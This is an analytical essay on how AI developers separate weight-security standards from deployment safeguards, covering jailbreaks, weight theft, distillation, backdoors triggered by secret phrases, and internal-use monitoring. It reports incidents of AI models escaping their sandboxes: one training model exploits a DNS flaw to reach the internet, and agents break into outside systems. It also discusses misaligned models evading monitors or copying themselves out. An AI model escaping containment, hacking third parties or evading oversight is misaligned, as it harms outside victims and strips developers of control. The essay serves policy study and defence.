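Suppose the harm figures in case A refer to a full year of access, and the developer closes each jailbreak after about five weeks, or a tenth of a year. Use of the product then contributes 1 instead of 10. If a stolen copy stays useful for three years, theft, including publication of the stolen weights, contributes about 6.4 instead of about 2.1. Theft is then the larger risk, even though the people the capability helps most could never steal the weights themselves. Which route is the larger risk in case A therefore depends on how long access lasts and how often stolen weights spread, and no company has published an estimate of either.

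This may overstate the difference between a jailbreak and a stolen model. An attacker who needs help with only one difficult step may get it in an afternoon, and patching the jailbreak later does not take back the answers. A patch does much more to hinder an attacker who needs help throughout a long project. A stolen model also becomes less useful as defences improve, and it adds little once equally capable models are publicly available.

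The figures also understate the harm from theft for other reasons. People find better ways to use a model after its release, and a thief can apply them to the stolen copy. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left some headroom in its capability tests in case somebody stole a model in the following months and improved it past a threshold, but said that such effects were very difficult to estimate. A developer may also never learn of a theft, whereas jailbreak attempts leave traces in its logs.

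A developer can also correct some mistakes more easily than others. If its filters are too weak, it can improve them, restrict access or withdraw the model. If its security is stricter than necessary, it can relax the rules, having lost some time and money. But if weak security lets somebody steal the weights, it cannot undo the theft. A developer that is unsure which level a capability needs should therefore lean towards the higher security level, and can be somewhat more experimental with its deployment safeguards.

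Taken alone, this argument would justify the highest security for every model, since no theft is reversible. Under Google's reasoning, however, the security needed also depends on what a thief could do with the copy and whether the world could adapt. The theft of a model that mainly helps with manipulation may be tolerable if social defences keep improving. Irreversibility matters much more when defences are hard to build, as they are for some pathogens, and it matters most for models that can advance AI research. A thief who has used a stolen model to build a better one no longer needs the original, so even recovering the copy would not undo the effects of the theft.

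## When each standard takes effect

Separate standards can also start on different dates. The developer saves copies of a model's weights throughout training. The early copies are of little use to a thief, but the late ones have most of the finished model's abilities, so weight security has to be in place during training. Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until release, because customers can't use the model before then.

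The gap between the two dates may be long. Suppose a dangerous model finishes training in January and goes on sale in July, and thieves have a 1% chance of taking the weights in any given month (an invented figure). By the launch, the chance that someone has stolen them is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. A developer that tightened its security only for the launch would have run that risk, however good its filters were.

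### Continuing to train with security alone

Anthropic's 2025 policy has the clearest rule. Its main text commits the company to restrict both deployment and further training if it can't show that it has the safeguards a threshold requires. A footnote allows training to continue as long as the company meets the ASL-3 Security Standard, whether or not it meets the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

Suppose Anthropic learns that a finished model, A, needs both ASL-3 standards, and the company meets neither. Meanwhile, it is training a larger model, B. Anthropic must track B's abilities during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and compare them with A's. Once B matches A, measured in effective compute, training must pause until Anthropic has met the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that this is enough for B. Anthropic can then continue training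 B even if the filters for A's product are still months away, but it can't offer unrestricted access to either model until those filters are ready.

This makes sense for outsiders, who would have to steal an unreleased model to use it. It doesn't address harm that employees or the model itself could cause before release. For a model past AI R&D-4, Anthropic also requires an affirmative case about misaligned goals, but the footnote leaves unclear whether training may continue before the company has written one.

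The rule also lets a company spend a great deal on a model that it isn't yet allowed to sell, and the more it has spent, the more it gains by deciding that its filters are good enough.

Google's 2026 framework has a similar rule for capabilities that people could misuse. Its deployment procedure for these capabilities covers external releases but not internal use or further development. The condition on weight security has no such exemption, so before further developing a model with these capabilities, Google must either apply the recommended security level or judge that its existing security is adequate.

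OpenAI's 2025 framework bases the timing on how dangerous the model is. At High, OpenAI needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. If a model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, OpenAI needs both during development, even if it never plans a release. It wants these safeguards to hold against outsiders, malicious insiders and a misaligned model, and the last two can be threats before any release.

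| Rule | When weight security must be adequate | When safeguards on use must be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Once a model needs it, and before training another as capable | Before deployment, though the red-teaming test covers only generally available products |
| Google, misuse capabilities | Before further development | Before external release |
| Google, AI research capabilities | Before further development | Before external release or high-risk internal use |
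| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry, cyber) | During development | Before external release; for cyber, also before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | During development | During development |

### The delay before a developer knows

A developer has to test a model to learn which standard it needs, and by then the weights already exist. A security requirement that depends on a test result can therefore take effect late.

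Anthropic required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. At the 35-fold yearly growth Anthropic estimated for recent years, effective compute quadruples in a little under five months. The company then aimed to finish the assessment and decide within about a month. A model could cross a threshold early in that interval, and the company might not find out until the end.

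Anthropic's main protection against this was the margin it left below each threshold. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Both precautions depend on the tests being reasonably accurate about how close the model is to the threshold.

The problem is more awkward for Google, because it carries out its formal capability assessment just before a model's first external release, when employees may already have used the model for months. Google also tests versions during development and sets "alert thresholds", which are intended to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These earlier checks matter more for weight security than the formal one, which comes too late to protect the model during training.

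### What happens when a standard is not met

Anthropic's 2025 policy provides two kinds of fallback for both the deployment and security standards. The milder kind is an interim measure that gives the same assurance as the full standard but can be introduced faster or more simply. If a product's safeguards fall short, Anthropic can block the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If several options are safe enough, it chooses the one that changes least for customers. If weight security falls short, Anthropic can move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network that meets the ASL-3 standard.

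If no interim deployment measure is good enough, Anthropic has to withdraw the product and offer a model below the threshold in its place. It can bring the original back once it meets the deployment standard. If no interim security measure is good enough, Anthropic has to delete the weights.

Withdrawing a product costs a company money until the withdrawal ends, but after deleting a model, the company would have to train it again to get it back. A company facing deletion therefore has a much stronger reason to persuade itself that an interim security measure is adequate. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw or delete a model, because interim protections were available. That is probably right for filters, which a company can tighten in a day. An isolated network is harder to set up at short notice, so a company that expects to rely on one should build it in advance.

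Deletion has to reach every copy of the model, including those that cloud partners hold and those saved during training. It is a useful last resort only if the company acts before a theft, because it can't remove a stolen copy.

Inadequate security tends to interrupt the product too, because a model moved to an isolated network can't serve the public. If security is adequate but the filters are weak, a company can withdraw the product, leave the weights where they are, and use the model to repair the filters. Under a single standard for both, that company would fail and might have to stop training because of a problem that only affects its customers.

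In 2026 OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported. Deactivation falls somewhere between withdrawal and deletion. It stops people from running a model on the company's systems, but a thief could still use the files unless the company also deletes or isolates them.

### Releasing a model in stages

Separate dates let a company train a model and use it internally before its product safeguards are ready. This helps safety as well as business, because developers need the model to build those safeguards. Red-teamers can't attack a filter properly without the model behind it, and the company can't find out which harmless questions the filter blocks without testing them.

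The company can then let in outsiders gradually, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Daybreak Red offers models for more advanced tasks, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Its models include GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI launched at the same time.

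Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 2% for the Daybreak Blue version and 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval for the Blue tier therefore made almost no difference for these requests, and the large gap was between Blue and Red.

Where OpenAI has relaxed its limits on the model's answers, it relies on controls on users. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. From 1 September 2026, individual Daybreak accounts also needed hardware security keys. Anthropic's trusted-user criterion calls for these kinds of control, which allow a company to serve a few hundred specialists well before it could safely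 serve everyone.

This kind of release can add to the work of protecting the weights. A specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber presumably has its own weights, and it already complies with most advanced hacking requests, so anyone who stole it could skip the fine-tuning that removes refusals. That saves a capable thief little effort, but it helps a less skilled person who obtains the files later.

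### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's Astra is a well-documented example of a company imposing requirements on a model before releasing it in stages, though almost all of the documentation comes from OpenAI.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security for its more capable models, including better protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments, and limits on network and tool access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, besides pausing work on Astra that fell short of these requirements, OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

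Astra had not gone on sale, so the pause applied to OpenAI's own work, and it came after the weights existed. OpenAI's announcement gives no date for when Astra first acquired these abilities. The need for a pause suggests that OpenAI did some of its earlier work on the model with weaker protection than it now thought necessary.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run. It prioritized safety and alignment research when moving paused work into the new secure environments. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that this used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. Some of the delay would have happened without Astra, since OpenAI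 was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. The dates therefore can't show how much delay the Critical finding alone caused.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra because the new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place. Astra itself was not yet on sale. OpenAI had judged its conditions for further training separately from those for release, much as Anthropic's footnote allows.

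When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In the company's tests with jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model's training didn't stop every request, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on stricter refusals for accounts it considered high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI intended to reduce these interruptions over time.

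OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. It released Astra broadly two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company had begun encrypting the copies of the weights it saves during training. OpenAI also required Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

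OpenAI was thus able to impose strict conditions on development in August and release most of the model's abilities in September while limiting access to the most dangerous ones. It is harder to judge how well OpenAI protected the weights. It did not specify in these announcements which class of attacker the new controls should stop, so outsiders cannot place the controls on RAND's scale. The limits on cyber functions are only a deployment safeguard and would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

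The case also complicates OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards on use during development. The new measures of early August mostly contained and monitored the model inside the company, and OpenAI was still strengthening its defences against malicious customers in the weeks before release. That order is sensible, since there were no customers to defend against in August. But the two standards still took effect at somewhat different times, even at the Critical level, where the framework appears to make them start together.

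### Further conditions on training

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run, a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's own account. A company can believe it has met a standard and later discover that it hasn't, so it may approve its controls before they work.

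Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, and it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Secure weights were enough for training to continue under Anthropic's 2025 policy, but they would not be under such a rule.

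OpenAI resumed training in October with its models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, employees can connect it to the wider internet, the company's code and its messaging system, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and live monitoring. OpenAI adds protection against misuse at scale when it releases the model externally. Under the 2025 framework, only some capabilities had separate conditions for internal use.

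OpenAI continued to release models in stages. On 5 November, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber that it also rated Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that selected Daybreak Red customers would get it first. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI was still withholding help with such tasks from many approved defenders.

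Independent evidence about the development stage may improve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR and three other organisations would get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the others will study how the models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. None of the assignments ITPro describes covers protecting weights from theft, so outsiders still have only OpenAI's own account of the controls it tightened in August.

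## Threats that fall between the two standards

A rival company can train its own model on millions of harmless answers from a developer's model, an employee can use an unfiltered internal version without copying it, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. None of these threats involves theft of the weights or a customer asking for dangerous help. Developers have mostly responded by extending one of the two standards to cover them.

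### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without permission by opening many accounts, sending many questions and training on the replies. The competitor doesn't need access to the weight files. The student may be weaker than the teacher, but it runs on the competitor's computers, where the teacher's classifiers don't apply.

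RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, which suggests treating it as a security problem, but Anthropic dropped it from its ASL-2 Security Standard in 2024. Controls on weight files don't stop someone who pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions distillation only as a way for OpenAI to make its own new models.

Product safeguards don't suit the problem either, because they are mostly designed to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with transparent reasoning, which no weapons classifier would stop. Anthropic recognises a distillation campaign when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

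That February disclosure described more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. All the figures in the table are minimums, and they cover different periods.

| Company named by Anthropic | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
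| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A business whose software calls the model automatically could easily send as many, so a strict limit on each account would also restrict legitimate customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. Those requests are especially hard to spot because real users wrote them.

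Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns to argue for them. But others report similar activity. The Decoder reported in February that Google had counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

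Much of the effort goes into extracting a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. OpenAI hides these steps in an encrypted block, which the customer's software receives and sends back with the next request. In July 2026, some users copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out its contents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, some of which may have failed. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July.

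OpenAI attributed a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to make its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database. They got at protected information by talking to the product, a route that an ordinary security audit might never test.

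OpenAI has since made this harder. In November it published an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the attackers succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success, up from about two.

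Hiding the reasoning may not stop distillation, though. OpenAI trained two student models from the same teacher on programming and defensive security tasks. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that ordinary users get. The student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student acquires, but the experiment suggests that a competitor willing to train further could manage with summaries alone.

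The main safety question is whether a distilled model becomes dangerous. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation from a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect. If the effect is large, a company could block every question about pathogens and still pass on some of its model's ability in biology.

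In practice, the teams that run the product handle distillation by banning accounts, checking identities and training classifiers to recognise the pattern. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Restricting access is probably the strongest defence, but it is also the most expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access.

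Distillation matters most for models that can automate AI research, because the organisations that would gain most from such a model have the computing power to train a student model on its outputs. A developer could meet Google's security level 4 for the weights and still sell its rivals the outputs they need to make a weaker version.

### Fine-tuning sold to customers

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads example conversations, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but a customer could still use the service to train away the model's refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights.

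Unlike a stolen model, the customer's version still runs behind the developer's classifiers. Anthropic also screens the customer's training data under its ASL-2 Deployment Standard. A determined customer might get around both, for instance by training the model to answer in a private code that the classifiers can't read.

Google's security measures are meant to prevent "unauthorized modification" of the weights, so they don't apply to changes that the developer itself makes on a customer's behalf. OpenAI treats customer fine-tuning as a matter of deployment. Turning on fine-tuning for an existing model can require a new review if the old assessment no longer fits, and OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the forms of access it may reserve for trusted users. It also adjusts its capability tests to the access it plans to give, for example by fine-tuning a model during testing if it will release the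 weights. The same test would make sense before selling fine-tuning, since customers could then make some of the same changes as someone who has the weights.

A developer can review the service as a whole more easily than each customer's private version of the model. It can't red-team every version, so for most it has to rely on the data screening and the classifiers.

### Models on a partner's computers

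Cloud companies run other developers' models on their own machines and sell access to them, so they hold copies of the weights and run some of the safeguards. Someone who took over a cloud company's systems could copy the weights, or run the model there with its filters off. Anthropic's ASL-3 standards extend to its cloud partners' systems, but as the dispute over insiders at cloud providers showed, it isn't clear which of the partners' staff the security standard must protect against.

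The 2026 distillation campaigns exposed a weakness on the deployment side. The networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February spread their requests across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so closing one route did not end the campaign. In the July campaign, OpenAI worked with outside providers to shut down accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, its next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own tools. This implies the protections had differed, even though OpenAI was responsible for both.

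Security failures at other vendors can also undermine a developer's safeguards. Anthropic reported that criminals stole AI access keys from companies that supplied software to one of their targets, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks at sign-up do little good if a supplier later leaks the customer's key.

In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked a third party's system over the internet. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured its systems. Both standards could have worked as intended, since nobody stole the weights and no customer misused the product. A developer could require its testers to isolate a model as strictly as the developer does, but neither standard's usual criteria cover containing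 a model.

### Employees and less restricted versions

Developers test for dangerous abilities using versions of a model without safeguards. These versions are also useful to a dishonest employee, or to a hacker who has taken over an employee's account. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop either of them, since the model's answers might fill only a few pages.

Anthropic and Google both rely on access controls here. Anthropic also uses monitoring, and Google also uses background checks, which are a reasonable defence against malicious recruits but a poor one against hijacked accounts. OpenAI's High safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment. Inside the company, OpenAI relies mainly on its security controls, which cover internal and external threats and limit each person's access to what their job requires.

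For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations cover only use of the product and theft of the weights, which leaves out an employee who queries an internal research version of the model. For AI that automates research, the recommendations do cover the most trusted insiders. There, Anthropic expects developers to need an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls or monitoring to enforce it.

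Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff. It calls this "eyes on everything". The plan is a public goal rather than a firm commitment. It would cover more than product filters do, because an employee who never triggers a classifier may still leave an unusual pattern in the logs.

### Tampering with weights or training data

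A saboteur can change a model instead of copying it, either by editing the weights directly or by adding training examples that teach the model to drop its refusals when it sees a secret phrase. The model would then pass ordinary tests and misbehave only for people who know the phrase. An outsider could try the same thing without breaking in, by publishing text that he expects developers to collect for training.

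Security standards cover tampering in principle, but measures against theft only partly prevent it. Two-person approval can stop a lone employee from altering the weights, but a cap on outgoing data doesn't help when the attacker sends no data out.

OpenAI asks for records of changes, approval by more than one person for critical infrastructure, and a way to undo changes. Anthropic hopes to use its logs to find training data that does not fit its public description of how Claude should behave. Such checks are probably the weakest part of the defence, because they have to find a few bad examples in an enormous amount of text.

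Tampering also affects deployment, because a secret phrase planted in the model would work like a jailbreak that no red team knows to try. The product's classifiers might still catch the model's answer. OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models account for tampering by addressing autonomous harm "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary".

Tampering with a model is easier to repair than theft if somebody notices in time. The developer can return to a clean copy if it kept one and knows when the change happened. If it has already used the altered model to write code or train its next model, it may have to check that work too.

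### Harm by the model during internal use

A model can also cause harm without a thief, a malicious customer or a dishonest employee. AI companies increasingly let models write code, run programs and use their internal systems, sometimes for hours. A misaligned model might weaken the safeguards on its successor, copy itself to computers outside the company, or break into another computer to finish a task.

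Google responded by extending its deployment safeguards to high-risk internal use, but only for AI research abilities and for models stealthy enough to undermine human control. If Google judges a stealthy model too risky, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes while it works.

Google also says that its security measures protect against "the model exfiltrating itself". This is reasonable for some controls, such as isolated storage and a cap on outgoing data, which work whether a person or a program copies the files. But RAND graded attackers by their number of people, money and time, and a model needs none of these if it already has an account inside the network. Google acknowledges in a footnote that RAND did not design its scale for the risks of AI research, but uses it as the most helpful reference available.

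OpenAI went further in 2025 and set out separate safeguards for a malicious user and for a misaligned model. To show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, it can argue that the model:

- can't carry out the harmful task without human direction
- applies human values even in unfamiliar situations
- follows instructions that rule out the harm
- works under oversight that would catch it
- lacks the permissions or connections it would need

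To support the oversight argument, OpenAI suggests that testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pose as one, and see whether the monitors catch it. To support the permissions argument, it suggests giving the model an easier version of the real security controls to break through. A model that fails is unlikely to defeat the real ones. OpenAI requires these safeguards at its High threshold for hacking, where it warns that a model able to get past monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

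The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from several developers reached external computers, showed a gap in this arrangement. OpenAI and Meta were testing their models, not deploying them. Google's deployment safeguards for internal use do not apply to "further development", which would include much work of this kind. Even a developer that had protected its weights well and built excellent filters for customers could have had its agents break into somebody else's network.

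OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs. In August it extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

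An agent could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, which may be soon enough to stop some attacks. In one case Anthropic reported, criminals using AI took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A more capable model might need much less time, so OpenAI also isolated its test environments, which can block an action before anyone reviews it.

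### A third standard for internal use

These changes raise the question of whether internal use should have its own standard, with thresholds and required safeguards like the other two. The best argument for one is that a model working inside the company poses a different threat. It may have legitimate access to the company's tools and data, and the main defences against it are tight permissions, close monitoring and evidence about how it behaves.

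Timing is another reason, because safeguards for internal use need to start with the first training run in which a capable model can use tools, perhaps months before anyone decides to sell it. A company that treats these safeguards as part of deployment may add them too late, as OpenAI's expansion of monitoring after the July incident suggests.

A written standard would also make omissions visible. OpenAI's 2025 table listed no safeguards on use at its High threshold for self-improvement, although a model at that level would do most of its work inside the company. If the table had included a separate column for internal use, OpenAI would have had to explain why it listed no safeguards there.

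Much of a third standard, however, would repeat the existing two. The security standard already covers isolation, access limits and logging, and the deployment standard covers monitoring for misuse. This overlap could leave teams unsure who is responsible for what. A standard for internal use would also combine threats that call for different measures. For example, a filter on dangerous questions helps against a dishonest employee but does little about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

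Google avoids some of this duplication by applying one procedure to every deployment it considers risky, inside or outside the company. However, Google decides which internal uses are high-risk, and development remains exempt. Google could remove the exemption without creating a new standard.

The objection that such rules add overhead and slow research is weaker but real, as OpenAI's monitoring overhead and paused research showed. Safety researchers work with the same models, so the rules slow them too, unless a company gives their work priority as OpenAI did.

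A separate requirement for internal use seems justified, whether or not a company calls it a third standard. It should cover training, testing and everyday work, and state how quickly staff must be able to stop a model. It would not address distillation, customer fine-tuning or a cloud partner's mistakes, which need better controls on outside access.

A standard for evidence would be harder to write than one for monitoring or isolation. Testers can attack a filter and count the failures, but a model that hides its aims may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. A company that lets its models write the monitoring code and analyse the logs could meet every requirement for internal safeguards without knowing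 whether the safeguards work.

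## Publishing the weights: when the two standards become one decision

Some developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released open-weight models, putting the files on a public website where anyone can download, change and run them. Publication gives everyone what a thief would get, so the developer has no secret left to protect. Its filters, account bans and logs no longer apply, and only the safeguards built into the weights remain. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

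While a developer keeps its weights private, it can fix weak filters and weak security separately. Before publishing them, it has to make a single decision about whether the model would be acceptable in anyone's hands with its safeguards removed, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

### What remains of each standard

Most of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard depends on the developer's control of the weights. After publication, Anthropic could still map the threats, but it couldn't patch a jailbreak on other people's computers, read the logs there, or give vetted users a different model from everyone else. Anthropic noted that its red-teaming tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass once the weights are out. It expected the same problem if a company sold unmoderated fine-tuning to untrusted users, so a badly run fine-tuning service can come close to publishing the weights. The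 2025 policy doesn't explicitly ban open release, but a published model could hardly meet the ASL-3 Security Standard either.

Companies that host an open model for their customers can add their own filters. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) suggests that hosts add a classifier to screen requests and replies. This protects the host's service, but an attacker can look for a host without filters or run the model themselves.

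The full version of Inkling needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips to run, and a compressed version needs four. Most individuals don't have that hardware, although they can rent it. A compressed version of the smaller model, Inkling-Small, needs only one B300, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

Protection against tampering, one part of weight security, is still useful after publication because somebody can alter an open model and pass it on as the original. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. The altered model leaked a project's credentials when given a trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the one the developer published. A signature can't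 reveal a backdoor that was there when the developer signed the file.

### Google's two exceptions

Google allows two exceptions to the security levels it recommends. One, described earlier, applies when rival models with similar abilities are no better protected. The other applies if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The framework doesn't list those benefits or explain how to weigh them. Supporters of open models usually point to defence. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, argued in a letter that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators used open models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified their work as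 an attack. This is a real benefit, but Google can't judge from a single case how much risk it should accept in return.

The exception for open release applies to every critical capability, including the full automation of AI research, for which Google otherwise recommends level 4, but it relaxes only the security requirement. Publishing weights is presumably an external deployment, so Google would still need a safety case, and it couldn't apply most of the misuse safeguards it lists, such as monitoring, account moderation and user verification, to a downloaded copy. Google could argue that rivals' public models already offer the same help with weapons or hacking, but it doesn't list that comparison among its considerations for AI research, so the safety case there would be much harder to make.

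### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented example of a developer making this decision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

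To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), assumed an attacker with technical skill, useful data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology and another on hacking, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

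| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and practice with a web browser | 264 challenges from hacking competitions |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Small gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal in outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
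| Compared with other open models | Usually the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

No version of gpt-oss completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints, and neither did o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability threshold, and the company published the weights.

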